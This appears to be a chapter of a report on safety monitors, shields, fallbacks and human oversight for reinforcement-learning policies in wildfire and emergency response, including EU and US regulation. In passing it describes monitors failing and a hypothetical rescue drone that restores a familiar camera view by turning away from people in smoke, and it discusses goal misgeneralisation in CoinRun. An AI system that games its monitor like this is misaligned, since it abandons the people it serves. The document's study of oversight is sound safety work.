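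*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) introduces a newer monitor that predicts failure by combining two signs, several unfamiliar observations in a row and high uncertainty about what to do next. A single unfamiliar image is weak evidence of trouble because robot policies can often handle a brief surprise. The monitor needs only a few successful runs for calibration and no examples of failure, which would be useful in disaster response, where such examples are rare and costly.

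### Steering back towards familiar conditions

Maguire, Ketz and colleagues (2021), in *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations*, used an autoencoder's reconstruction error both to detect unforeseen situations and to choose actions. They trained the autoencoder on camera images from a simulated car on roads without obstacles. When the error is about to exceed a set limit, their system takes over the throttle, brake and steering for 30 steps. It tries an action, measures how fast the error grows, and updates a statistical model of which actions slow that growth. It uses the first few actions to explore, then concentrates on what has worked best. The researchers assume that a more familiar view usually means a safer position.

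They tested the system in nine scenarios with an unfamiliar obstacle in the road, such as a parked car or a vending machine.

| Response | Collisions avoided at 20 km/h | Collisions avoided at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the growth of the error | 71% | 68.8% |
| Random actions | 24% | 25% |
| No action | 0% | 0% |

The researchers triggered the response by hand at 30 km/h, so only the slower test includes detection. The system detected obstacles from about eight metres away on average, which leaves 1.4 seconds before impact at 20 km/h. It performed worse on curved roads, avoiding only a quarter of collisions in one scenario. Maguire and colleagues did not compare it with braking hard, which might have worked better, since a car at 20 km/h can stop within about three metres on a dry road once the brakes are on.

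The method would be hard to use in firefighting. Thirty actions at ten-minute intervals would take five hours. Familiar conditions are also not always safe for the people who need help. For example, a rescue drone could make its camera image look normal again by turning away from the smoke and leaving the people under it.

More recent systems use large pretrained models to find a response. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes two such systems for robots. AESOP compares the current situation with past experience and uses a language model to select a fallback. FORTRESS creates new fallback plans and accepts one if it avoids known failure states, so its check can't rule out kinds of failure that nobody has recorded.

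### Blocking orders that break a rule

A *shield* is a program that checks each action against explicit rules and blocks the unsafe ones. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) place the shield either before the policy, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the policy, where it replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one.

Suppose a fire service wants to ensure that no aircraft flies beyond its return range:

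1. The team writes a rule that a program can check: every aircraft must be able to reach its base with three minutes of charge left.
2. It builds a simple model of what the rule depends on, including each aircraft's position, speed and charge.
3. A program works out which orders could break the rule, either immediately or later.
4. During the fire, the policy proposes an order for each aircraft.
5. The shield passes the safe orders and replaces the others, for instance with an order to return.

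The third step requires the program to plan ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before it reaches the edge. Similarly, an aircraft ten minutes from base with 15 minutes of charge can still get home, but if it won't get another order for ten minutes, it has to turn back now. The model can leave out the fire, which keeps it small enough to check.

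Suppose one of the battery-powered firefighting aircraft, which fly for 27 minutes on a charge, cruises at 90 kilometres an hour and needs five minutes over the fire. In still air, it reaches a fire 12 kilometres from base in eight minutes, so the whole trip takes 21 minutes and the shield allows it. If a wind of 50 kilometres an hour blows from the base towards the fire, the aircraft arrives in about five minutes but needs 18 to get back, so the trip takes 28 minutes. The shield follows its rule correctly and still allows the trip, but its guarantee holds only in still air, and the battery runs out about a minute before the aircraft reaches base.

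If the team assumed this wind at all times, the longest permitted trip would shrink from about 14 kilometres each way to just under 10, even on calm days.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off for shields that learn their model from data. If a pump never fails in ten trials, the simplest estimate of its failure rate is zero, but the paper's formula at 95 per cent confidence allows for any rate up to 31 per cent. Robust shields guard against the worst value in each such range. In tests on small simulated tasks, including Pacman, shields built on simple estimates often missed the required safety level when data were limited. The robust shields met it but earned less reward, and sometimes could not be built when there was too little data. The researchers measured each safety rate over only 15 episodes, so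 the rates are rough. The data came from a simulator, so the guarantee covers only what that simulator can represent.

Software can now automate much of the work of building a shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that turns the rules of a grid game into an exact model, calculates the risk of every action in every state, and blocks the unsafe ones.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids needing a complete model by training a critic to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely. This made training considerably safer on simulated navigation tasks. But the critic can also be wrong in unfamiliar states, so it gives weaker protection than a proof based on a correct model.

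### Learning when to ask for help

A shield would not stop a policy from skilfully pursuing the wrong goal if doing so broke no rule. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that systems should recognise unfamiliar situations and ask a person for help. One person could then supervise many systems without watching each constantly.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking an expert for help improved an agent's results in CoinRun, the game in which agents had learned to run to the end of the level and ignore the coin. The expert was a second agent trained with coins in random places. Asking for help did improve results. But when the agent asked based on uncertainty about its next action, it made most requests after reaching the far wall and few as it passed the coin. Asking equally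 often at random moments worked better than asking based on this uncertainty, and about as well as asking when the images looked unusual.

To find out why, the researchers trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. One received the raw image and called the expert 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the first agent's internal representation of the image and called the expert less often with the coin present (6.1 per cent) than without it (13.4 per cent). This suggests that the first agent's network did not represent the coin, which it had not needed during training. A monitor that relies on a policy's internal state may miss whatever the policy has learned to ignore, such as a town that was always downwind in training.

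In a later version Plaut describes, the expert kept control for the rest of the level. Requesting help when the ensemble disagreed still did no better than requesting it at random. In one of the two best methods, the agent requested help with a fixed probability at every step, so it was more likely to do so in levels that took a long time. Plaut notes that this works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. In a wildfire, an hour spent on the wrong flank could lead to the loss of a town.

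An agent that learns only by trying actions can't discover which mistakes are permanent without making them. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that, under strong assumptions, access to a mentor can solve this problem. Over T steps, both the number of questions and the total reward lost relative to the mentor grow more slowly than T, so the agent eventually performs nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

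This can take a very long time. The bound on lost reward grows as T<sup>(2n+1)/(2n+2)</sup>, where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. With one dimension, halving the bound on the average loss takes 16 times as many steps. With 69, the number of inputs to the firefighting network, it takes 2<sup>140</sup> times as many, a 43-digit number. Real performance could be much better than this worst-case bound, but the theorem is little reason for a fire service to expect a self-sufficient agent after a few hundred fires.

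The proof also assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two states are, and that what it learns in one state applies to similar ones. The second assumption can fail at a threshold, for example when a slightly stronger wind carries embers across a river.

Plaut also describes a theorem for an agent without a mentor. The agent can abstain in any state and gradually learns how far from familiar conditions it can safely act. The theorem assumes that abstaining is always safe and that each state is independent of the one before. Neither assumption holds in a wildfire, which keeps spreading while the agent abstains.

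### Choosing a fallback

The fallback for a firefighting system has to be a working plan, because crews may be left in the path of the fire if the system stops giving orders. A delivery robot, by contrast, can often stop safely in a corridor. Every large disaster is also new in some way, so a monitor that is very sensitive to unfamiliar conditions would switch the policy off in the emergencies the agency bought it for.

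| Fallback | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Works immediately, and officers can check it in advance | Cannot adapt to a change that its designers did not foresee |
| Optimizer | Can include a new limit, such as a closed airport, without retraining | Depends on current data and a model of the disaster |
| Human team | Can use information that never reaches the software | Needs time to understand the situation and take over |

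A fixed rule is the easiest fallback to prepare, but an optimizer can do more. The power-grid controller's fallback computes the best next action within the network's limits. In the study by Boussioux and colleagues, optimization assigned fire crews better than simple rules did, at least in the study's own fire model. But if a policy and its fallback both rely on a model in which fires spread too slowly, both will send crews to a fireline they can't finish in time.

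A human team can respond to a radio call about a blocked road that isn't on any map, but it may not be able to take over within one ten-minute step. Plaut therefore suggests that a system act cautiously until help arrives. For a wildfire, this could mean switching to a fixed rule that keeps crews near their escape routes and aircraft close enough to return to base while an officer reviews the situation.

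Agencies also need to test the handover, because the fallback starts from whatever situation the policy has created. The fixed rule's 0.588 on Salamis comes from runs in which it fought every fire from the start. It could do much worse if it took over two hours into a fire, with half the aircraft out of charge and the rest on the wrong side of the island.

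## Human oversight of recommendations

An agency can have an officer check the policy's orders while everything appears to be working, as well as after an alarm. The three possible arrangements differ most in what happens when the officer is busy.

| Arrangement | How it works | If the officer does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The officer accepts or rejects each order before it goes out | The order waits |
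| Veto | Each order goes out after a short delay unless the officer stops it | The order takes effect |
| Supervision | The policy gives orders directly, and the officer steps in when something looks wrong | The policy carries on |

Requiring an officer to approve every order creates a lot of work, though it sounds like the safest option. The firefighting policy gives each of ten aircraft a new tactic every ten minutes, or 60 orders an hour for one fire and 1,440 over a full day. An officer who approves them all has one minute per order, or 20 seconds with three fires at once, and no time left for the radio.

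Many of these orders will repeat the previous one, so the software could show the officer only the changes. But this would hide one of the more likely failures, in which the wind turns and the policy keeps every aircraft where it was.

Vetoing orders takes less effort than approving each one, but if ten orders arrive together and go out after two minutes unless vetoed, the officer has 12 seconds to consider each. The records then don't distinguish an order that nobody had time to read from one that an officer judged sound.

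### Accepting wrong advice, rejecting right advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output, for example by accepting a wrong recommendation without checking it. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a correct one. Measures against one mistake can make the other worse, because an officer who becomes more suspicious will reject more recommendations, both right and wrong.

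Suppose 3 of the 60 orders in an hour are wrong. The officer catches two of them but also replaces three good orders with worse ones. Four bad orders go out instead of three, so the review does slight harm. If the same policy is used in an unfamiliar valley, 20 of its 60 orders might be wrong. An officer with the same habits would catch about 13 of those and replace about two good ones with worse ones, which cuts the number of bad orders from 20 to nine.

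These figures are invented, but they show why human review is most useful in the conditions where a policy is brittle. They also assume that the officer stays equally alert, which may be too optimistic. If a policy makes one mistake in 500 orders, the officer sees about eight hours of good orders between mistakes. Months of this are poor preparation for a fire the policy can't handle.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

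*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen et al., 2021) reports a randomised trial of how people respond to computer advice in real emergencies, run at Copenhagen's emergency medical service. Every second during an emergency call, a model estimates the probability that the patient's heart has stopped, and it can alert the dispatcher when that probability passes a threshold. The model is a classifier that was not trained with deep RL and doesn't plan a series of actions.

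Between September 2018 and December 2019, the model flagged 5,847 of the 169,049 calls it processed. The researchers randomly assigned 5,242 of the flagged calls to two groups. For calls in one group, the dispatcher saw a conspicuous alert on the main screen and could follow or ignore it. For calls in the other, the software recorded the alert but hid it. After the researchers removed false alerts and some other calls, such as those where someone had already started resuscitation, 654 confirmed cardiac arrests remained.

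| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant (p = 0.15 for recognition), but the counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about two percentage points to a gain of about seven, so the alerts may still have been useful. Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial around a ten-point difference, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5 per cent of these arrests, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points. Dispatchers also handled calls both with and without alerts, and may have learned from the alerts they saw.

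Even so, in 22 calls the dispatcher failed to recognise a cardiac arrest despite a correct alert on the screen. The model's alerts came early enough to help, about 20 seconds before the dispatchers reached the same conclusion.

The dispatchers had some reason to doubt the model's alerts. Across all the calls, the model detected 85.0 per cent of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers 77.5 per cent, but only 17.8 per cent of the model's alerts were correct, compared with 55.8 per cent of the dispatchers' suspicions. Following every alert in both groups would have caught 54 more arrests and sent out 1,519 more ambulances on full emergency response, or about 28 for each extra arrest. A city might accept the resulting 2.7 per cent increase in emergency dispatches on a normal day, but after an earthquake, with every ambulance already out, the extra trips could lead to more deaths than they prevent.

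The main analysis excluded false alerts, so it can't show how often an alert led a dispatcher to identify a cardiac arrest that hadn't happened. The trial therefore provides evidence about dispatchers ignoring correct advice, but little about automation bias. A dispatcher also makes one judgement about one call and soon learns more from the caller, whereas an officer who reviews a firefighting plan may not find out for hours whether it was good, and never finds out what the alternative would have done.

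Blomberg and colleagues conclude that an accurate model is not enough, and that they should have trained the dispatchers better. They also recommend reducing false alerts. An agency that buys a firefighting policy based on its scores would face the same problem, because those scores come from simulations in which every order is followed.

### Warning an operator before a blackout

Supervision is easier if the policy can alert the officer when to step in. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 competition that tested this ability in software agents. The agents ran a simulated electricity network for a week at a time in five-minute steps. Power lines disconnect if they stay overloaded, which can overload other lines and cause a blackout. About once a day, an opponent built into the simulator cut one line for several hours.

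An agent could raise an alarm and name which of three areas it predicted would have trouble. To stop agents from raising alarms constantly, the organisers gave each one an "attention budget", which represented a human operator's patience. Each alarm used one point, and the budget held at most three points and refilled at 1.5 points a day. An agent with no points left had to wait 16 hours before it could raise another alarm.

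The organisers judged that an operator needs about 35 minutes to study a problem and act. A warning counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout, and lost a third of its value if it named the wrong area:

alarm score = 100 × [1 − ((35 − m)/25)²] × A

Here m is the number of minutes between the warning and the blackout, and A is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for a wrong one. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but its published scores fit only the squared version.)

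| What the agent did | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| Avoided a blackout | 100 |
| Warned 35 minutes ahead, right area | 100 |
| Warned 35 minutes ahead, wrong area | 67 |
| Warned 20 minutes ahead, right area | 64 |
| Warned 20 minutes ahead, wrong area | 43 |
| Gave no valid warning before a blackout | −200 |

The alarm score made up 30 per cent of the total, and the cost of running the network made up the rest. Without the large penalty for failing to raise an alarm, an agent could have ignored the operator and concentrated on running the network.

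The two best agents each avoided a blackout in 16 of the 24 test weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of its eight. Before the winner's other three blackouts, the alarm came only ten minutes ahead, often after the opponent had cut a major line. The warnings were also vague about location. Judging by the published scores, only one of the nine valid warnings named the right area.

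Most alarms were not followed by a blackout. The winning agent raised about 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test. Some of the alarms with no blackout may have marked real danger that the agent then escaped, but an operator would still have had to drop other work each time.

Both agents combined a learned model with search or hand-written rules. The winner used a neural network to predict the effects of its actions, searched up to four steps ahead, and raised an alarm if it found no way to relieve an overload. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, also describes this alarm rule. The runner-up relied mostly on hand-written rules and used a small learned model to judge whether an alarm was appropriate.

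In another experiment, Marot and colleagues attached the same simple alarm to two agents, one that never acts and one that searches for corrective actions. The alarm went off whenever one power line was out of service and another was overloaded. Both agents ended all 24 month-long tests in a blackout.

| Alarm rule | Valid warnings for the agent that never acts | Valid warnings for the agent that acts |
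|---|---|---|
| A line is out and another is overloaded | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| The same, plus a simulation of losing one more line | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The better agent was harder to supervise. Many alarms were for overloads it could fix, and these used up the budget, while the failures that remained had more complicated causes. A fire service could see the same effect after upgrading a policy, because the old warning signs would still appear, but mostly in fires the new policy can handle.

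No human operators took part in the contest. Its attention budget assumes that an operator responds to every warning until the points run out, but the dispatchers in Copenhagen often had good reason not to respond. The contest therefore measures whether software can give a useful warning, but not whether an operator would respond to it appropriately, which supervision also requires.

### What an officer needs to see

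An order such as "send the seaplanes to the town" gives an officer very little to check. To judge it, the officer needs to know what else the aircraft could do, what would probably happen in each case, how certain those forecasts are, and whether the fire resembles those the system was trained on.

A policy trained with PPO supplies almost none of this by itself. It outputs probabilities for its actions, but a probability of 90 per cent on one tactic is not a 90 per cent chance of success. The critic's estimate of the return is closer to a forecast, but it combines every kind of loss in a single number. A simulator can do better by running each option many times from the current situation. The figures in this example are invented:

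| Plan for the next hour | Fires contained | Fires that reach the village |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended: move the seaplanes to the town | 70 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Keep them on the eastern flank | 66 of 100 | 15 of 100 |

The difference in containment could easily be due to chance, because its margin of error is about 13 percentage points, but the difference for the village probably isn't. The officer can see that the main reason to move the aircraft is to protect the village, and can reject the plan if the village is already empty. Separate columns also let the officer weigh homes against forest without relying on how the designers weighed them in the reward.

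Comparing whole plans works better than comparing single orders because a single order usually changes the outcome less than chance does, as the FLARE replays showed. An officer who saw a forecast for each of 60 orders would mostly see random variation.

These forecasts share the simulator's errors, and more runs will only make a wrong answer look more certain. The officer therefore also needs a warning when conditions are unfamiliar, preferably with a specific cause such as "wind stronger than in any training fire", because a novelty score of 40 doesn't show what to look into. Such warnings have to be rare enough for people to keep reading them, which is difficult with the false-alarm rates of current detectors.

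The officer can check the policy's recommendations against information the policy does not use. Fraunhofer's *An AI-Driven Platform to Better Protect the Public* (2026) describes RegioGuard-PRO, a dashboard under development for German public agencies and local governments. It will combine data from various sources to help decision-makers recognise a crisis early and work with other responders. If a dashboard like this shows a road closure that the policy has no input for, the officer has a concrete reason to reject a route along that road.

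It is less clear whether explanations help. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* points out that the Copenhagen model did not explain its alerts. The model could have displayed the caller's words that raised the probability most, such as a remark about strange breathing. Dispatchers might then have followed more of the correct alerts, but the trial did not test this.

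A fair test would randomly assign calls to an alert with or without an explanation, and count both the cardiac arrests that dispatchers missed and the false alerts they accepted. Counting only how often dispatchers followed the alerts would be misleading, because more than four in five of the Copenhagen alerts were false. An explanation that made every alert more convincing would mostly have sent more ambulances unnecessarily.

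### European law

The European Union's AI Act puts the strictest duties on systems that it classifies as high-risk. Point 5(d) of its Annex III includes systems that dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatching them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this to several cases close to those in wildfire and flood research:

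| System | Status in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Predicts how a wildfire might spread, with no link to dispatching | Outside point 5(d) |
| Predicts a wildfire and clearly recommends how to allocate staff | High-risk, even though staff make the decision |
| Interprets fire or flood risk before a probable emergency, to help place crews in advance | Exempt if analysts and the commander evaluate and confirm the priorities |
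| Trains responders in simulated disasters | Outside point 5(d) |

The firefighting coordinator would almost certainly be high-risk if a European fire service used it to direct aircraft, even with an officer in charge. The Venice flood policy is harder to classify. It recommends where to use crews and sandbags, but it can do so hours before the water arrives and leaves the decision to an officer. The second and third rows of the table both describe advice that people confirm, and the draft separates them mainly by how early and how direct the advice is. A vendor could try to obtain the exemption by describing its recommendations as preparation.

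The Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, says that the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output and override it. They must also remain aware of automation bias. A stop button or similar procedure must halt the system "in a safe state". A firefighting policy would therefore have to switch to a fallback when stopped.

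Article 14 of the Act generally requires at least two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for emergency dispatch orders, such as one that sends a crew into a fire. With ten minutes between decisions, requiring a second person to confirm each order might do more harm than good.

Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The appropriate level for a wildfire policy is still unsettled. A containment rate of 98 per cent in the training location might satisfy an assessor who did not ask for tests elsewhere.

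The AI Act makes the provider, the organisation that develops the system, responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and they question how anyone could enforce a duty to make people aware of something. Workload, for example, is part of the context, and a provider that puts a warning about over-reliance on every screen still does not control how many fires the fire service assigns to each officer.

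None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for systems listed in Annex III, partly because the technical standards are late. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a fire service that adopts a policy next year could use it for more than two years before the duties apply.

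The same amendments relax the Act's rule on staff training. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must take measures to support that understanding. This matters for oversight because the Copenhagen researchers blamed some of the ignored alerts on too little training.

### American federal rules

In the United States, the main requirements come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum that OMB, the White House budget office, issued to federal agencies in April 2025. No title on the White House list of memoranda up to 24 June 2026 suggests a replacement.

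The memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. AI is presumed high-impact when its output is such a basis in safety-critical functions of emergency services, or for movements of vehicles and aircraft that could seriously injure people. As in Europe, a system stays in this category even when a person is involved in the decision.

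Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results expected in real use, and someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment of its effects. During use, the agency must watch for changes in the conditions of use, which is close to a duty to look for distribution shift. It must also train operators and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. Agencies had one year, until April 2026, to document these practices, and must safely stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

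Agencies can avoid the requirements in several ways. Small, short pilot programmes are exempt, although agencies must still apply the practices where they can. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would raise the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. An agency could also argue that an officer's judgement, not the policy's recommendation, is the principal basis for a decision. It must put that argument in writing and normally has to publish a summary. The argument would be hard to defend if the agency's officers approved every order within seconds.

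OMB doesn't require an agency to wait for human approval when an automatic safety mechanism has to act immediately to prevent harm, but the agency must still decide who is accountable. A shield that orders an aircraft home before its battery runs out would be such a mechanism.

The rules bind federal agencies, so they would cover a policy that the US Forest Service used on its own fires, but they do not directly bind a county fire department or the company that sells it software.

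### Matching oversight to the time available

People can catch errors that checks within the software cannot. For example, a nurse might call to say that 12 residents of a care home can't climb into a bus. An officer might see that a plan would save a hillside but lose a street, and know that the public would rather save the street. In each case the person has information or authority that the policy lacks, and needs enough time to use it.

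In Venice, forecasts arrive hours before the water, so an officer would have time to review each measure and call the crew that would carry it out. When an aircraft is about to run out of charge, there is no time for that review, and an automatic rule is safer than relying on an officer who may be looking at another screen.

Aircraft tactics fall in between. An officer could approve one plan an hour instead of 60 orders, such as protecting the town and keeping every aircraft east of the river. The policy would choose tactics within that plan, and a shield would enforce its limits. The officer would no longer check individual orders, so some bad ones would get through. But one decision considered for an hour may be more useful than 60 made in a minute each, particularly if the officer can change the plan as soon as the wind turns.

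An agency can test whether any of these arrangements works by planting errors in an exercise. The trainers replace some of the policy's orders with ones they know are wrong, then count how many planted errors the officers catch and how many good orders they reject. Planting only 20 errors gives a rough estimate. If the officers catch 18, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent.

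An exercise to test whether officers catch the policy's errors should last a full shift, because an officer who catches every error in the first hour may miss most of them in the eighth. Ordinary records can't show this decline. If an officer approved all 1,440 orders in a day, the policy may have been faultless and the officer careful, or the officer may have stopped reading the orders.
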